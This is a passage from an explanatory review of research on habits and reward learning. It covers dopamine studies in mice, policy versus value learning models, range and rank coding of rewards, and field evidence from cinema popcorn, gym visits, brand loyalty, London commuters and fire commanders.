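Greenstreet and colleagues showed that mice need the tail of the striatum to perform this task well, and that dopamine there strengthens links between sounds and turns. The main gap for a theory of habit is that they did not devalue the water, so they did not show that the trained mice would have kept turning for water they no longer wanted. They also did not show that blocking the dopamine signal would have stopped a habit from forming. The mice learned only one simple task, and nobody has shown that the same signal produces habits in people.

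Daw, whose work with Niv and Dayan produced the cached-value account, raised a different concern in The Transmitter's *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits*. Reward prediction errors can be negative, and dopamine dips when an expected reward fails to arrive. Similarly, if a mouse has a link of 0.9 between a sound and a left turn but doesn't turn left, the action prediction error should be −0.9. Daw said that finding such a negative signal would make the case more conclusive. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who helped lead the study, replied that an animal often tenses its muscles to hold back a movement, which could produce a positive signal. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. In their model of the recordings, the researchers set negative errors to zero because they never saw dopamine in the tail of the striatum dip when the mice acted.

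Dopamine in the tail of the striatum also rises after threats, such as a puff of air or a loud noise. Other researchers have proposed that it signals errors in predicting danger. Greenstreet and colleagues found threat responses in some of the same mice. They suggest that different dopamine neurons may carry the two signals, but leave this for later work.

Habits and goals may also be less separate than in a model with two controllers. Balleine and Dezfouli describe an experiment in which rats alternated between two actions that earned different foods. After the rats had stopped responding because neither action earned food any more, the experimenters gave them the first action's food for free. The rats then performed the second action, which had usually come next, rather than the first. Devaluing the free food didn't weaken this effect. But in a similar experiment, the rats responded less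 vigorously after the experimenters devalued the food that the selected action earned. A cue therefore seems to have selected the action regardless of value, while the value of the result affected how vigorously the rats performed it.

*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) combines habits and goals in one decision, without an arbiter. In its model, evidence from both builds up over time, much as in the drift diffusion model. A devalued food could then become somewhat less attractive without the animal switching modes of control.

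### Looking for habits in people

Psychologists have found it hard to produce habits in people in the laboratory. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) reports that only one study had shown that extra training makes people insensitive to devaluation, and that two larger studies failed to reproduce the result. Participants may notice that the experimenter has devalued a reward and work out what to do. Most experiments are also shorter than the time people take to form a habit at home. Habits are easier to detect when people have less than about 600 milliseconds to respond, because they don't have time to override the familiar response.

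Nebe and colleagues designed two tasks to separate repetition from reward. In one, they independently varied how often participants chose an option and how much money it earned. In the other, participants followed instructions to choose some options more often than others and never earned anything for a particular choice. Both tasks included training over several days, a stable set-up and time pressure.

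Options that participants had chosen more often during training led to stronger habits at test. The task without rewards is particularly relevant to the dispute about cached values, because participants had no external reward from which to learn a value. But values could still have played a part. The snack experiments suggested that people may come to value an option more after choosing it, and Nebe and colleagues raise the possibility that frequent choices gradually change how much people like the options. A preference formed this way could influence choices through a value even if the experimenter paid no money.

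The same participants completed four established tasks: two devaluation tasks, a contingency degradation task and one that measures how far people rely on cached values instead of planning. If all six tasks measured the same tendency, people who scored high on one should usually have scored high on the others. Nebe and colleagues found no evidence that they did. The scores were also not associated with participants' reports of their daily habits on three questionnaires.

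A person's result in one habit task is a poor guide to how they will behave in another. This may be because psychologists use the word "habit" for several different things, or because some tasks measure individual differences too inaccurately to correlate with other measures, even if they produce a clear average effect. This inconsistency is also a problem for the cached-value account, because researchers have often treated reliance on cached values as a measure of habit.

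### Whether habits serve goals

Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, think that goals drive even habits like that of a professor who walks up to the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for building work. In their view, people adjust their habits when an outcome becomes less valuable or less likely, but slowly, because they pay little attention to the results of routine actions. They think a habit that continues after its original goal has gone probably serves a different goal.

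Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, argue that a familiar setting triggers a habit directly. The professor's surroundings brought the old route to mind without his having a goal of using that door. A habit can still suit a person's goals. Someone who wants to be safe may fasten their seatbelt out of habit, without thinking of safety each time. People can also override a habit if they notice that it conflicts with their goals and are motivated enough.

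Wood and colleagues mainly object that nobody can test their opponents' view in practice, because if an experiment rules out one goal, a defender can always suggest another. They quote the psychologist Jan De Houwer, who defends a similar position and has acknowledged that it can lead to an "irrefutable claim". The criticism is fair when a researcher names the goal only after seeing the behaviour, but it has less force if the researcher names it in advance and predicts that the habit will weaken when the goal changes.

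Some experiments come close to such a test. In one, hungry participants practised choosing carrots until it became a habit. They then kept choosing carrots when M&M's were available, whatever their implicit attitudes to the two foods, as measured by an indirect test. In another study, people with a strong habit of taking the bus kept taking it whether they described their reason as getting to school or as reducing their carbon footprint. These results make it unlikely that the obvious goals drove the choices. Participants could still have had some other aim, such as finishing the carrot task quickly, but anyone defending that explanation would have to show that changing the aim changes the choice.

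Evidence from brain damage is harder to explain with hidden goals. Parkinson's disease, which affects parts of the striatum, impairs people's ability to learn habits from practice, but they can still learn such tasks flexibly by using facts they remember. People with amnesia show the reverse pattern. If every habit were a goal-directed action that had become routine, we would not expect damage to impair each kind of learning separately. Kruglanski and Szumowska could answer that practised and unpractised actions both serve goals but use different brain circuits. That is possible, but they would then need to explain what makes practised actions goal-driven.

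Wood and colleagues' claim that people adjust habits slowly fits the animal experiments, in which even well-trained rats stop pressing a lever once it delivers food they dislike. Wood and colleagues can explain this as the rats overriding a habit after noticing its result. Balleine and Dezfouli report a finding that favours this explanation. Rats whose circuits for goal-directed control had been damaged or inactivated kept pressing even when the lever delivered devalued food that they would not eat.

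Habits could be independent of current goals, as Wood and colleagues argue, and still need reward to form. They describe habits as forming when people repeat rewarded actions in a stable setting. A cached value could make someone repeat an action that no longer serves any goal, because the value reflects past rewards. Experiments in which people repeat actions that were never rewarded are therefore a better test of whether habits need stored values than experiments that change what people want.

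## How people learn from reward

In Nebe and colleagues' experiments, people formed habits by repeating choices that never earned them anything. But repetition alone can't teach people which option is worth repeating. Someone who tries two cafés and then keeps going to the better one has learned from the results. They may keep a cached value for each café and update it after every visit. Or each good or bad visit may directly change how inclined they are to go back, without any stored values.

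### Learning a value or learning a policy

Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) argue in *Value-free reinforcement learning* that direct policy learning explains several findings about behaviour and the brain more simply than value learning does.

A policy learner has a weight for each action, which reflects only how strongly it tends to take that action. It can choose between two actions, A and B, by the logistic rule, with these weights in place of utilities. After each choice, the learner works out:

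change = learning rate × (reward − average reward) × (1 − chance of the chosen action)

It adds this change to the weight of the action it took and subtracts the same amount from the weight of the other action. The general form of this rule is called REINFORCE, and *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* gives a version that does not subtract the average reward.

Suppose a value learner and a policy learner make the same four choices and get the same rewards. The value learner starts with a value of 0.5 for each action and has a learning rate of 0.5. It chooses by applying the logistic rule to three times the difference between the values. The policy learner starts with equal weights and has a learning rate of 1. It averages all earlier rewards together with an initial guess of 0.5.

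| Choice and reward | New value of A | New value of B | Value learner's chance of B next | Average reward before this choice | Policy learner's chance of B next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 32% | 0.5 | 38% |
| A pays 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.75 | 33% |
| B pays 0 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 13% | 0.83 | 14% |
| B pays 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 18% | 0.625 | 12% |

After three choices the two learners behave almost identically, but they respond in opposite ways to the fourth reward, which is 0.5. The value learner becomes more likely to choose B, because the reward is more than it expected from B. The policy learner becomes less likely to choose B, because the reward is less than its overall average.

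The two learners also differ in the long run. If A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0.5, the value learner's estimates settle at those amounts and it keeps choosing B 18% of the time, while the policy learner chooses B less and less.

These differences depend on the exact rules. A policy learner that doesn't subtract the average would also have become more likely to choose B after the fourth reward. Researchers therefore usually fit complete models of both kinds and compare them. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) reports that a policy learner described nine mice better than a value learner with the same number of adjustable settings. *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* (2025) also found that simple policy rules fitted mice better than similarly simple value rules. Both studies looked at mice learning a new task, and a more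 elaborate value learner might fit better.

### What a policy learner still has to evaluate

Fox and Loewenstein (2025) object in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that policy learning isn't free of values. Suppose door A gives 1 point and ends the game, while door B gives nothing but leads to a room with 5 points. A learner that uses only the immediate reward will strengthen its tendency to take door A. To learn that B is better, it has to credit the choice of B with the 5 points that came later. This total is an estimate of the value of choosing B, based on a single attempt.

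In many experiments, each choice has only one immediate reward. The reward then equals the total, so it is easy to overlook that the learner needs the total. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) also disputes the claim that policy learning bypasses value.

Fox and Loewenstein are right that a learner of this kind has to judge its results on some scale. But it can discard the judgement as soon as it has adjusted its weights. When it next chooses between the doors, it has no estimate of what either one is worth. The lack of estimates still contradicts the value-first account, which requires them at the time of the choice.

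Policy learning isn't necessarily simpler. A value learner can update its estimates after every step, but a basic policy learner has to remember the whole sequence of actions until it knows the total reward. Fox and Loewenstein argue that measuring a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable settings ignores this demand on memory.

### Mistakes that people repeat

*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) looked for value learning in seven data sets from 594 people. In each block of the main task, participants saw two to six different pictures, one at a time, and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. Every picture appeared 10 to 15 times, and the feedback was always truthful.

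With two pictures, people can remember what happened last time. They use working memory, which stores information immediately but holds only a few items and soon loses them. With six pictures, people learned more gradually. In earlier models, including Collins's own, the gradual part of learning came from cached values.

Collins tested this explanation by examining people's mistakes. Suppose key 2 is correct for a picture of a cat, and a participant has already pressed key 1 twice. A value learner that starts with a value of 0.33 for each key and has a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the value of key 1 to 0.30 and then 0.27. Key 3 stays at 0.33, so the next mistake should more often be key 3. If each press instead strengthens the link between the cat and the key, the strength for key 1 rises from 0.33 to 0.40 and then 0.46, so the next mistake should more often be key 1.

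When there were few pictures, people clearly avoided their earlier mistakes. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that had blocks of that size. In two datasets, it reversed late in learning when there were many pictures, and people tended to repeat whichever mistake they had made more often. Random guessing doesn't explain the pattern, because enough guessing to produce it would have made people much less accurate than they were.

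A value learner that ignored errors completely could not explain the pattern either. Working memory still has some influence with six pictures, so a model combining the two predicted that people would still avoid old mistakes. The slow process had to push people toward repeating those mistakes. In the best model, it strengthened the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, right or wrong, much as in the repetition model of habit.

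The best-fitting version of this slow process allows an error to strengthen a link, but more slowly than a correct answer does, so correct keys could gain some advantage even without working memory. Collins's description of the process as indifferent to outcomes is therefore slightly too strong. Still, an error never weakens a link, whereas it should lower a cached value.

### How memory and repetition imitate value learning

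Working memory uses rewards but can't keep track of many pictures. The slow process has no such limit, but it can't identify which key is right. Together they can look like a single process that learns values, because working memory affects which actions a person repeats.

Suppose slot machine A pays out 80% of the time and machine B 20%. A person remembers only the last result from each machine, plays the one that paid last time, and guesses if they tie. In the long run, this person plays A 80% of the time, or about 16 of every 20 plays. If each play strengthens the link to the machine played, with a learning rate of 0.1 and starting from zero, then after 16 plays on A and four on B the links reach 0.81 and 0.34. A researcher could easily mistake these strengths for learned values, although they depend only on how often the person played each machine.

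Collins found the same effect in simulations with 20 or 50 choices. On its own, the slow process chose at random. When working memory had enough influence, the slow process learned a preference that was stronger when the two options' chances of reward differed more, as a value learner would. This resemblance may not last, because nothing weakens the links in these simulations. If the person in the example kept playing for several hundred rounds, both links would approach 1 and the slow process would no longer favour A.

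### How far the result extends

In one of the seven datasets, 34 people learned three or six pictures per block from unreliable feedback. The correct key earned positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time. A single failure was therefore weak evidence that a key was wrong, which gave people a reason to average several results. A combination of working memory and repetition again fitted best. But for this dataset, Collins allowed the working-memory process to average recent results, using a formula like the value learner's plus forgetting. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a slow, lasting average than against averaging in general.

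Collins also tried a model that combined working memory, repetition and value learning. It fitted slightly worse after a penalty for its extra parameters, but could reproduce the pattern of mistakes. She therefore doesn't rule out that value learning contributes, and suggests it might be easier to detect in other tasks. Results from tests given long after learning, without feedback, have been consistent with standard value-learning accounts.

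*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) presents evidence that people learn from reward in a way that repetition can't explain. Each round of the task has two steps. People first choose left or right. Left usually leads to a green screen and right to a yellow one, but the colours are swapped 20% of the time. A second choice, made on the coloured screen, determines the reward.

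Suppose a person goes left, unexpectedly arrives at the yellow screen and wins. Someone who plans ahead should go right next, because that usually leads to yellow, while someone who relies on cached values should go left again, because a win followed that choice. People in earlier studies showed a mixture of both patterns. Critics suggested that the second pattern came from people planning two actions as a single sequence, such as "left, then right", and repeating a sequence that won.

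Morris and Cushman replaced the simple wins and losses with scores from −5 to 5. Under this scoring, planning whole sequences no longer produces the pattern expected from cached values, but people in two experiments still showed that pattern. The pattern depends on the reward, so a process that strengthens every choice equally could not produce it. A policy learner could produce it, because a win would raise its weight for going left. The experiments are good evidence that rewards directly affect later choices, but they don't show that people store the rewards as values.

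### Memory beyond a running average

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) asked what information about the past a model needs to predict people's choices. In their task, 862 people repeatedly chose one of four options and received between 1 and 100 points each time. The average payout of each option drifted over 150 rounds, so participants had to keep learning.

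The researchers started with the best standard model they could find. It updates a running average for each option, lets an option's value fade when the person chooses something else, and allows for a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. They then replaced parts of this model with artificial neural networks, which can learn almost any formula from data. They tested how well each model predicted the choices of people whose data they had not used to fit it. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

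| Model | What it uses to update the chosen option's value | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Latest reward and old value, in a fixed formula | 60.6% |
| Flexible formula | Latest reward and old value, in any formula | 60.8% |
| Formula with context | Also the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Formula with memory | Latest reward and a learned memory of earlier rewards | 68.3% |
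| Unrestricted neural network | Any information about earlier choices and rewards | 68.3% |

The first two rows are the most informative about running averages. Allowing any formula produced no significant improvement, and the network learned one close to the standard formula. The standard model therefore fell short because the old value contained too little information about the past, not because of how the model combined that value with a new reward.

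The model with memory still gives each option a number and tends to choose the highest. But it calculates the chosen option's new number from the latest reward and a memory of rewards over short and long periods, without using the old number. So the same 70 points can make an option look very attractive or only mildly attractive, depending on what the person has earned so far and how many rounds have passed.

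For the same latest reward, people were more likely to stay with an option whose payout had risen than with one whose payout had fallen. A running average fails to explain this pattern because it predicts the opposite. Suppose the average starts at 50 and the learning rate is 0.5. If an option pays 40 points and then 60, the average ends at 52.5. If the option instead pays 80 and then 60, the average ends at 62.5, so a value learner should be more likely to choose it again.

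People also chose the same option many times in a row, then briefly tried all four in turn. The model with memory reproduced this better than the simpler models. Some of its advantage could come from distinguishing between different types of people, since the researchers fitted one model to everyone. Their checks suggest this doesn't explain the main result, but can't completely separate the two effects.

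### Programs that overwrite the old value

In the preprint *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write short computer programs that predict choices. Their system repeatedly edited the programs, kept those that fitted the data best, and then simplified them as far as it could without losing too much accuracy. The human task was the same as in Eckstein and colleagues' study, and the data are probably the same too, so the agreement between the two studies isn't independent confirmation.

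The researchers found that they could further simplify the programs for people so that the latest reward replaces the chosen option's old value, although the programs at first seemed to contain an ordinary value update. If an option with a value of 70 gives 40 points, its new value is 40. The values of the other three options drift towards an average of recent rewards from all options.

This arrangement can explain why people prefer rising payouts. An option that pays 40 and then 60 ends with the same value, 60, as one that pays 80 and then 60. But recent rewards are higher on average in the second case, so the other options look better and the person is more likely to switch. More generally, people should be more likely to repeat a choice when its latest reward is higher, and less likely when earlier rewards were higher. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in people's choices.

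They also found that a single switch to another option could erase the tendency to repeat a choice, as it did in two of the programs. When people had a fairly long run of choosing the same option, the longer the run, the less likely they were to return to that option after leaving it. A link that grows stronger with each repetition would make them more likely to return. The slow process in Collins's model may therefore not apply to a task in which payouts keep changing and people have a reason to switch.

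The programs for animals were different. The fruit fly programs still updated values gradually, though at a changing rate. The monkey programs usually kept an image's novelty separate from its value, whereas earlier models had treated novelty as a bonus on the same scale as reward. Keeping the two separate better explained how strongly monkeys preferred new images at first. This is some evidence against a common currency, but a program can fit behaviour well without matching what happens in the brain. Kasenberg and colleagues present their programs as hypotheses to test.

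The studies by Collins, Eckstein and Kasenberg are all evidence against the idea that people learn mainly by updating a running average for each option. Only Collins's slow process doesn't use values, and it works alongside a memory that records outcomes. The models in the other two studies store a number for every option and compare those numbers at the time of choice, as the value-first account requires. But the options in those studies differed only in points, and a person who remembers that one button last gave 60 points and another gave 40 can choose between them without a scale that also covers food, effort or risk.

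### Range or rank

If people store learned values, they may store either the actual amounts or how each reward compares with others. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, studied this in eight experiments with 500 people. In the first, participants learned about symbols in separate sets. The symbols in one set paid about 14, 32 and 50 points, and those in another paid about 14, 50 and 86. Two more sets had only a low-paying and a high-paying symbol. Participants then chose between symbols from different sets, without feedback.

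Under range coding, the stored value is:

(reward − lowest reward in the set) / (highest reward in the set − lowest reward in the set)

A symbol that pays 50 then has a value of 1 in the first set, where it is the best, and 0.5 in the second, where it is in the middle. People did choose it less often when they had learned about it as the middle symbol. A learner that stored actual amounts would value it the same in both sets.

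The results also counted against divisive normalisation. Dividing each reward by the total for its set would give the 86-point symbol a value of 0.86 when the only alternative is worth 14 points, but 0.57 when the set also includes a 50-point symbol. People should then have liked the best symbols less if they came from larger sets, but if anything they liked them slightly more.

Range coding didn't explain everything. People chose the 86-point symbols more often than the best symbols from sets whose top value was only 50, so they had kept some information about actual amounts. They also chose the middle symbols almost as rarely as the worst ones, although range coding places the middle symbols halfway between the worst and the best. Bavard and Palminteri suggest that people transform the range values nonlinearly. A policy learner might produce a similar pattern, because once it mostly chooses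 the best symbol in a set, further learning does little to separate the others. But participants' explicit ratings of the symbols agreed closely with their choices, which is easier to explain if they had learned something about each symbol's worth.

Brain imaging also suggests that people learn relative values. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (2017) reports that activity in the striatum increased with the difference between the chosen and unchosen outcomes, and decreased with the difference that participants expected. This pattern matches a prediction error for relative reward, but it doesn't show whether the brain uses ranges or ranks.

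Bavard and Palminteri's sets can't distinguish range coding from rank coding either, because each middle symbol is halfway between the others on both measures. A test needs unevenly spaced rewards. Suppose the symbols in one set are worth 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 points, and those in another are worth 0, 50, 80, 90 and 100. The 50-point symbol is halfway through the range in both sets, but it beats three of the four other symbols in the first and only one in the second. People who then choose between the two 50-point symbols should have no preference if they code rewards by range, but should prefer the one from the first set if they code by rank.

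We can also keep the rank the same and change the range. If one set pays 0, 50 and 100 points and another pays 40, 50 and 140, the 50-point symbol is in the middle of both by rank. Its range value is 0.5 in the first set and 0.1 in the second, so range coding predicts a preference for the symbol from the first set, and rank coding predicts indifference. A combination of the two, as in Parducci's range-frequency theory, predicts a preference in both tests. In 2023, William Hayes and Douglas Wedell reported two experiments in which range and rank models make different predictions. The results were most consistent with models that include rank.

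## Practised and expert decisions outside the laboratory

In most learning experiments, people repeat a choice for an hour or a few days. Commuters and shoppers repeat theirs for years, and a fire commander may have decades of practice. But researchers working outside the laboratory rarely control what people did before the study. If someone makes the same choice every day, it is hard to tell whether repetition has made it a habit or the person likes that option best each time.

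### How much of the day people repeat

In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) gave students a wristwatch that chimed every hour and asked them to write down what they were doing at each chime. In the first study, 70 students recorded one action per chime for one day. In the second, 209 students recorded everything they were doing at each chime for two days. An action counted as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and usually in the same place. By this definition, 35% of the actions in the first study and 43% in the second were habits. The second figure may be higher because these students could also list side activities. In *Habits—A Repeat Performance*, Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006) put the share at about 45% in student and community samples.

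These percentages measure how much of people's behaviour is repeated, not how they decide what to do. Washing and getting up were among the most habitual activities, but a student who brushes their teeth every morning probably also wants clean teeth.

The students' thoughts are more informative. In the first study, they were thinking about something unrelated during 60% of habitual actions and 29% of other actions. The gap was smaller in the second study, at 51% and 36%. Repeated actions evidently need less attention, as we would expect if a familiar setting triggers them. But the watch usually chimed when an action was already under way, so the students may have deliberated before they started, just as somebody who daydreams while driving to work may have thought about whether to take the car.

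### Stale popcorn

Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, applied the devaluation test for habit to cinema popcorn. They gave 98 people at a campus cinema a free box each and showed them 15 minutes of film trailers. About half the boxes contained fresh popcorn and the rest week-old popcorn. Another 60 people ate the same popcorn in a meeting room while watching music videos. Afterwards, everyone rated the popcorn and reported how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

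People with strong popcorn habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. The table shows how much less of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale, in percentage points:

| Habit of eating popcorn at the cinema | In the cinema | In the meeting room |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 11 |
| Moderate | 20 | 17 |
| Strong | 10 | 23 |

In the cinema, people with strong habits ate about 63% of the box, and the 10-point difference between fresh and stale popcorn was not statistically significant. Neal and colleagues conclude that these people ate equal amounts of both, which is too strong because the margin of error runs from about 23 points less stale popcorn to 4 points more. The better evidence is that the effect of staleness depended on the combination of habit and place, although this result was only just significant. The people in the two places may also have differed in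 other ways, since the researchers recruited one group from people waiting to see a film and the other through flyers.

In a second experiment, everyone sat in a cinema, but some people had to eat with their non-dominant hand. According to a University of Southern California news release, these people ate much less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, even if they had strong habits. The researchers think the unfamiliar movement interrupted the habit. But eating with the non-dominant hand is also harder, and people may not think stale popcorn is worth the effort.

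Rats soon stop pressing a lever that delivers food they dislike, but the cinema-goers kept eating popcorn they could taste was stale. The two cases aren't quite comparable, because the rats' food had made them ill. The cinema-goers rated the stale popcorn 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they found it unpleasant but not disgusting.

### Gym visits and clean hands

In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023), Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues looked for habits in much larger records. They analysed more than 12 million gym check-ins and more than 40 million opportunities for hospital staff to wash their hands, which electronic badges had recorded. According to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, after exclusions the data covered over 30,000 gym members for four years and over 3,000 hospital staff for almost 100 shifts.

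The researchers fitted a separate logistic model to each person. For gym-goers, the model predicted whether the person would go on a given day from factors such as the day of the week and the time since the last visit. For hospital workers, it predicted hand-washing from the room, the time into the shift and earlier hand-washing. The researchers held back about 15% of each person's data to test the model. They counted a habit as formed when the person's behaviour stopped becoming more predictable, which took about six months for the gym and a few weeks for hand-washing.

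Exercise is more complicated than hand-washing, which may explain part of the gap. In *Habits, Quick and Easy*, people rated exercise the most complex of 25 behaviours and hand-washing the second simplest. But hospital workers also get far more practice. The original data contained about 7,600 hand-washing opportunities per worker in about a year, or roughly 150 a week. Someone who goes to the gym three times a week makes 78 visits in six months. Hand-washing therefore becomes a habit in less time, but not necessarily after fewer repetitions.

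People can be predictable without acting from habit. Someone who loves a Monday dance class and decides afresh each week whether to go will also be at the gym every Monday. The researchers therefore looked at responses to a programme that rewarded people for going more often, and found that more predictable gymgoers responded less. This fits the idea that habits are insensitive to rewards, but it would also happen if predictable people already went as often as their week allowed.

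The supplement to the study, *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data* (2023), is less favourable to the habit explanation. In it, Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues report no evidence that people were insensitive to changes in reward that should matter in these settings. They also left out hospital workers who washed their hands on more than 80% of occasions, because the method works badly when people nearly always do the same thing. That decision was statistically sound, but it removed the workers most likely to have a strong habit.

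### Buying the same brand

*Habitual purchase and consumption* (Ji and Wood, 2007) cites a 1977 finding that about a quarter of housewives' supermarket purchases repeated past choices. A shopper may buy the same margarine every week because each purchase makes the next more likely, which economists call inertia, or because they have always liked that brand best.

Differences in taste can look like inertia when researchers pool data from many shoppers. Suppose half of all shoppers buy brand A 90% of the time, the other half buy it 10% of the time, and nobody's last purchase affects the next. A shopper who has just bought A is probably one of those who like it, so the chance that they buy it again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After a purchase of B, the chance of buying A is 18%.

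The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi addressed this problem in 2010, using records of American households' purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. They let tastes vary very flexibly between households and still found inertia. They then shuffled the order of each household's purchases. In the example above, shuffling makes no difference, because each shopper's purchases are independent. But if each shopper liked both brands equally and repeated the last purchase 82% of the time, shuffling a long series of purchases would lower the repeat rate to about 50%. In the real data, shuffling eliminated the inertia, so the order mattered.

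Drifting tastes could also produce this inertia, as the studies of repeated snack choices showed. Dubé and his colleagues checked for this by looking at purchases made at a discount. A shopper who buys a brand because it is cheap this week has not revealed a temporary craving for it, so drifting tastes give little reason to expect a repeat purchase. The researchers concluded that drifting tastes did not account for the inertia.

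The researchers also considered whether this inertia, the tendency to buy the same brand again, arose because shoppers were avoiding the effort of looking for alternatives or because they were still learning which brands they liked. In the first case, a prominent display of a rival brand should weaken inertia, and in the second, inertia should change as a household gained experience. The data fitted neither explanation well, and they concluded that buying a brand creates loyalty to it.

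In their model, loyalty is extra utility for the brand bought last time. This follows the usual definition of habit in economics, in which past choices raise an option's current subjective value (Camerer, 2021). For the shopper who likes two brands equally but buys the same brand again 82% of the time, the logistic model gives the last brand an extra 1.5 units of utility. If ten cents off the price is worth half a unit, the other brand has to be 30 cents cheaper before the shopper is equally likely to buy it. These numbers would be the same if seeing the familiar tub triggered the movement of picking it up. The study separates repetition from stable liking, but it can't show whether repetition changes a value or strengthens a link between seeing the tub and picking it up that involves no value.

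### Commuters who had to change route

In February 2014, a 48-hour strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. Many commuters had to find another way to work for two days and could then go back to their usual route. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to see whether they did. The study covered people who had travelled during the morning rush hour on each of 18 working days without a strike, and compared commuters whose usual journey the strike had disrupted with those whose usual journey was still possible.

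About 5% of the disrupted commuters kept their new route, according to *The economic impact of the strike will be* (2015), a forum post about the study. These people had been free to take the new route all along, so their earlier use of the old one did not reflect a stable preference based on full information. Habit alone does not explain their behaviour either, since an old habit should have led them back to their old route and two days are hardly enough to form a new one. The remaining commuters are harder to interpret, because they may have gone back out of habit or because they had tried the alternative and liked it less.

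One likely reason people had overlooked better routes is that they lacked information. London's Underground map distorts distances so much that the correlation between distances on the map and on the ground is only 0.22. People still ride between Covent Garden and Leicester Square, which are 260 metres apart. Commuters from areas where the map is more distorted were more likely to make a lasting change of route.

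A person who wants the best possible journey may still be right not to look for it. Suppose trying an unfamiliar route takes an extra ten minutes on average, and one untried route in 20 would save two minutes on each of 230 morning trips a year. The expected saving is 0.05 × 2 × 230 = 23 minutes in the first year, so a trial is worthwhile. If the better route saves only half a minute per trip, the expected saving falls to about six minutes, and staying with the familiar route makes sense. Larcom and colleagues think search costs alone are unlikely to explain what London's commuters did, but their conclusion depends on what people expected to find, which travel records don't show.

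The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1955 that people often search only until they find an option that is good enough, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. A commuter who satisfices keeps the first tolerable route without ranking the others.

### How fire commanders decide

Experts sometimes work in a similar way when a decision is urgent. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. Klein had expected them to compare at least two plans. Most said they had not compared options at all, and they often said they had not made a decision. The researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently, and found signs of a side-by-side comparison at fewer than 12% of them.

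Klein's account of what the commanders did instead is called the recognition-primed decision model. It has the following steps:

1. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, such as a fire spreading upwards inside a wall. This brings to mind what to watch, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do.
2. If events don't match these expectations, the commander looks for more information and reconsiders what type of situation it is.
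3. Otherwise, the commander imagines carrying out the usual action in this particular place. In a routine case, they skip this step and act.
4. If the imagined action works, the commander orders it. If it nearly works, they adjust it, and if it fails, they imagine the next action that comes to mind.

In one of Klein's cases, a woman had fallen from a road bridge and was lying across the metal supports of a sign. The leader of the rescue team thought of a harness, imagined fitting it and lifting her, and saw that this could injure her. He rejected another piece of equipment in the same way. Then he thought of a ladder belt, pictured the rescue going well and used it.

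An expert who accepts the first workable option neither ranks a set of options nor scores them. We learn from the rescue leader's decision that the belt passed his test and two other devices failed, but not which of those two was worse or how the belt compared with equipment he never considered. His decision fits neither the value-first account nor the comparison-only account, because he checked each option only against what the situation required. His test may still have involved a graded judgement, such as how likely the woman was to be hurt. In that case he did evaluate options, but one at a time, and he stopped when he found an acceptable one.

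The main weakness of this evidence is that it relies on recall. The commanders described dramatic events afterwards, and may have forgotten ideas they dismissed within a second. They may also have made their decisions sound more orderly than they were. Klein and other colleagues later asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. The first moves the players thought of were much better than randomly chosen legal moves. This supports the claim that skilled people can often rely on their first idea, though thinking aloud may change how people think.

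First ideas are not always good, even when an expert feels sure of them. In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long been the more sceptical of the two, agreed that expert intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had a proper chance to learn. Firefighters and chess players get prompt feedback on many of their decisions, but people who forecast distant political events do not.

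### The first pass that comes to mind

Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab tested a similar idea in 2003 with 85 handball players. They showed them video scenes of an attack and froze the picture when the player with the ball had to act. The viewers immediately said what they would do, such as pass to the left or shoot. They then had time to name other options before saying which they now thought best. Experienced coaches judged how good the options were.

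The players named only two or three options per scene, and their first ideas were on average better than their later ones. Their final choice differed from their first idea in about 40% of cases. Players who named more options tended to make worse final choices.

Johnson and Raab call the strategy of going with an early idea "take the first". In their theory, players think of options in order of how strongly their experience links each one to the scene, so a skilled player usually thinks of a good one first. Suppose a player's first three ideas deserve ratings of 8, 6 and 5. A player who always takes the first gets 8. One who considers all three and picks the first 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time gets 7 on average. Considering more ideas makes the result worse because the player can't reliably tell which is best.

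The experiment can't prove that naming more options caused the worse choices, since players may name more when they are unsure. Players also had far longer to think than they would in a match. Raab and Johnson later followed players over time, recorded their eye movements, and found that more expert players had better first ideas.

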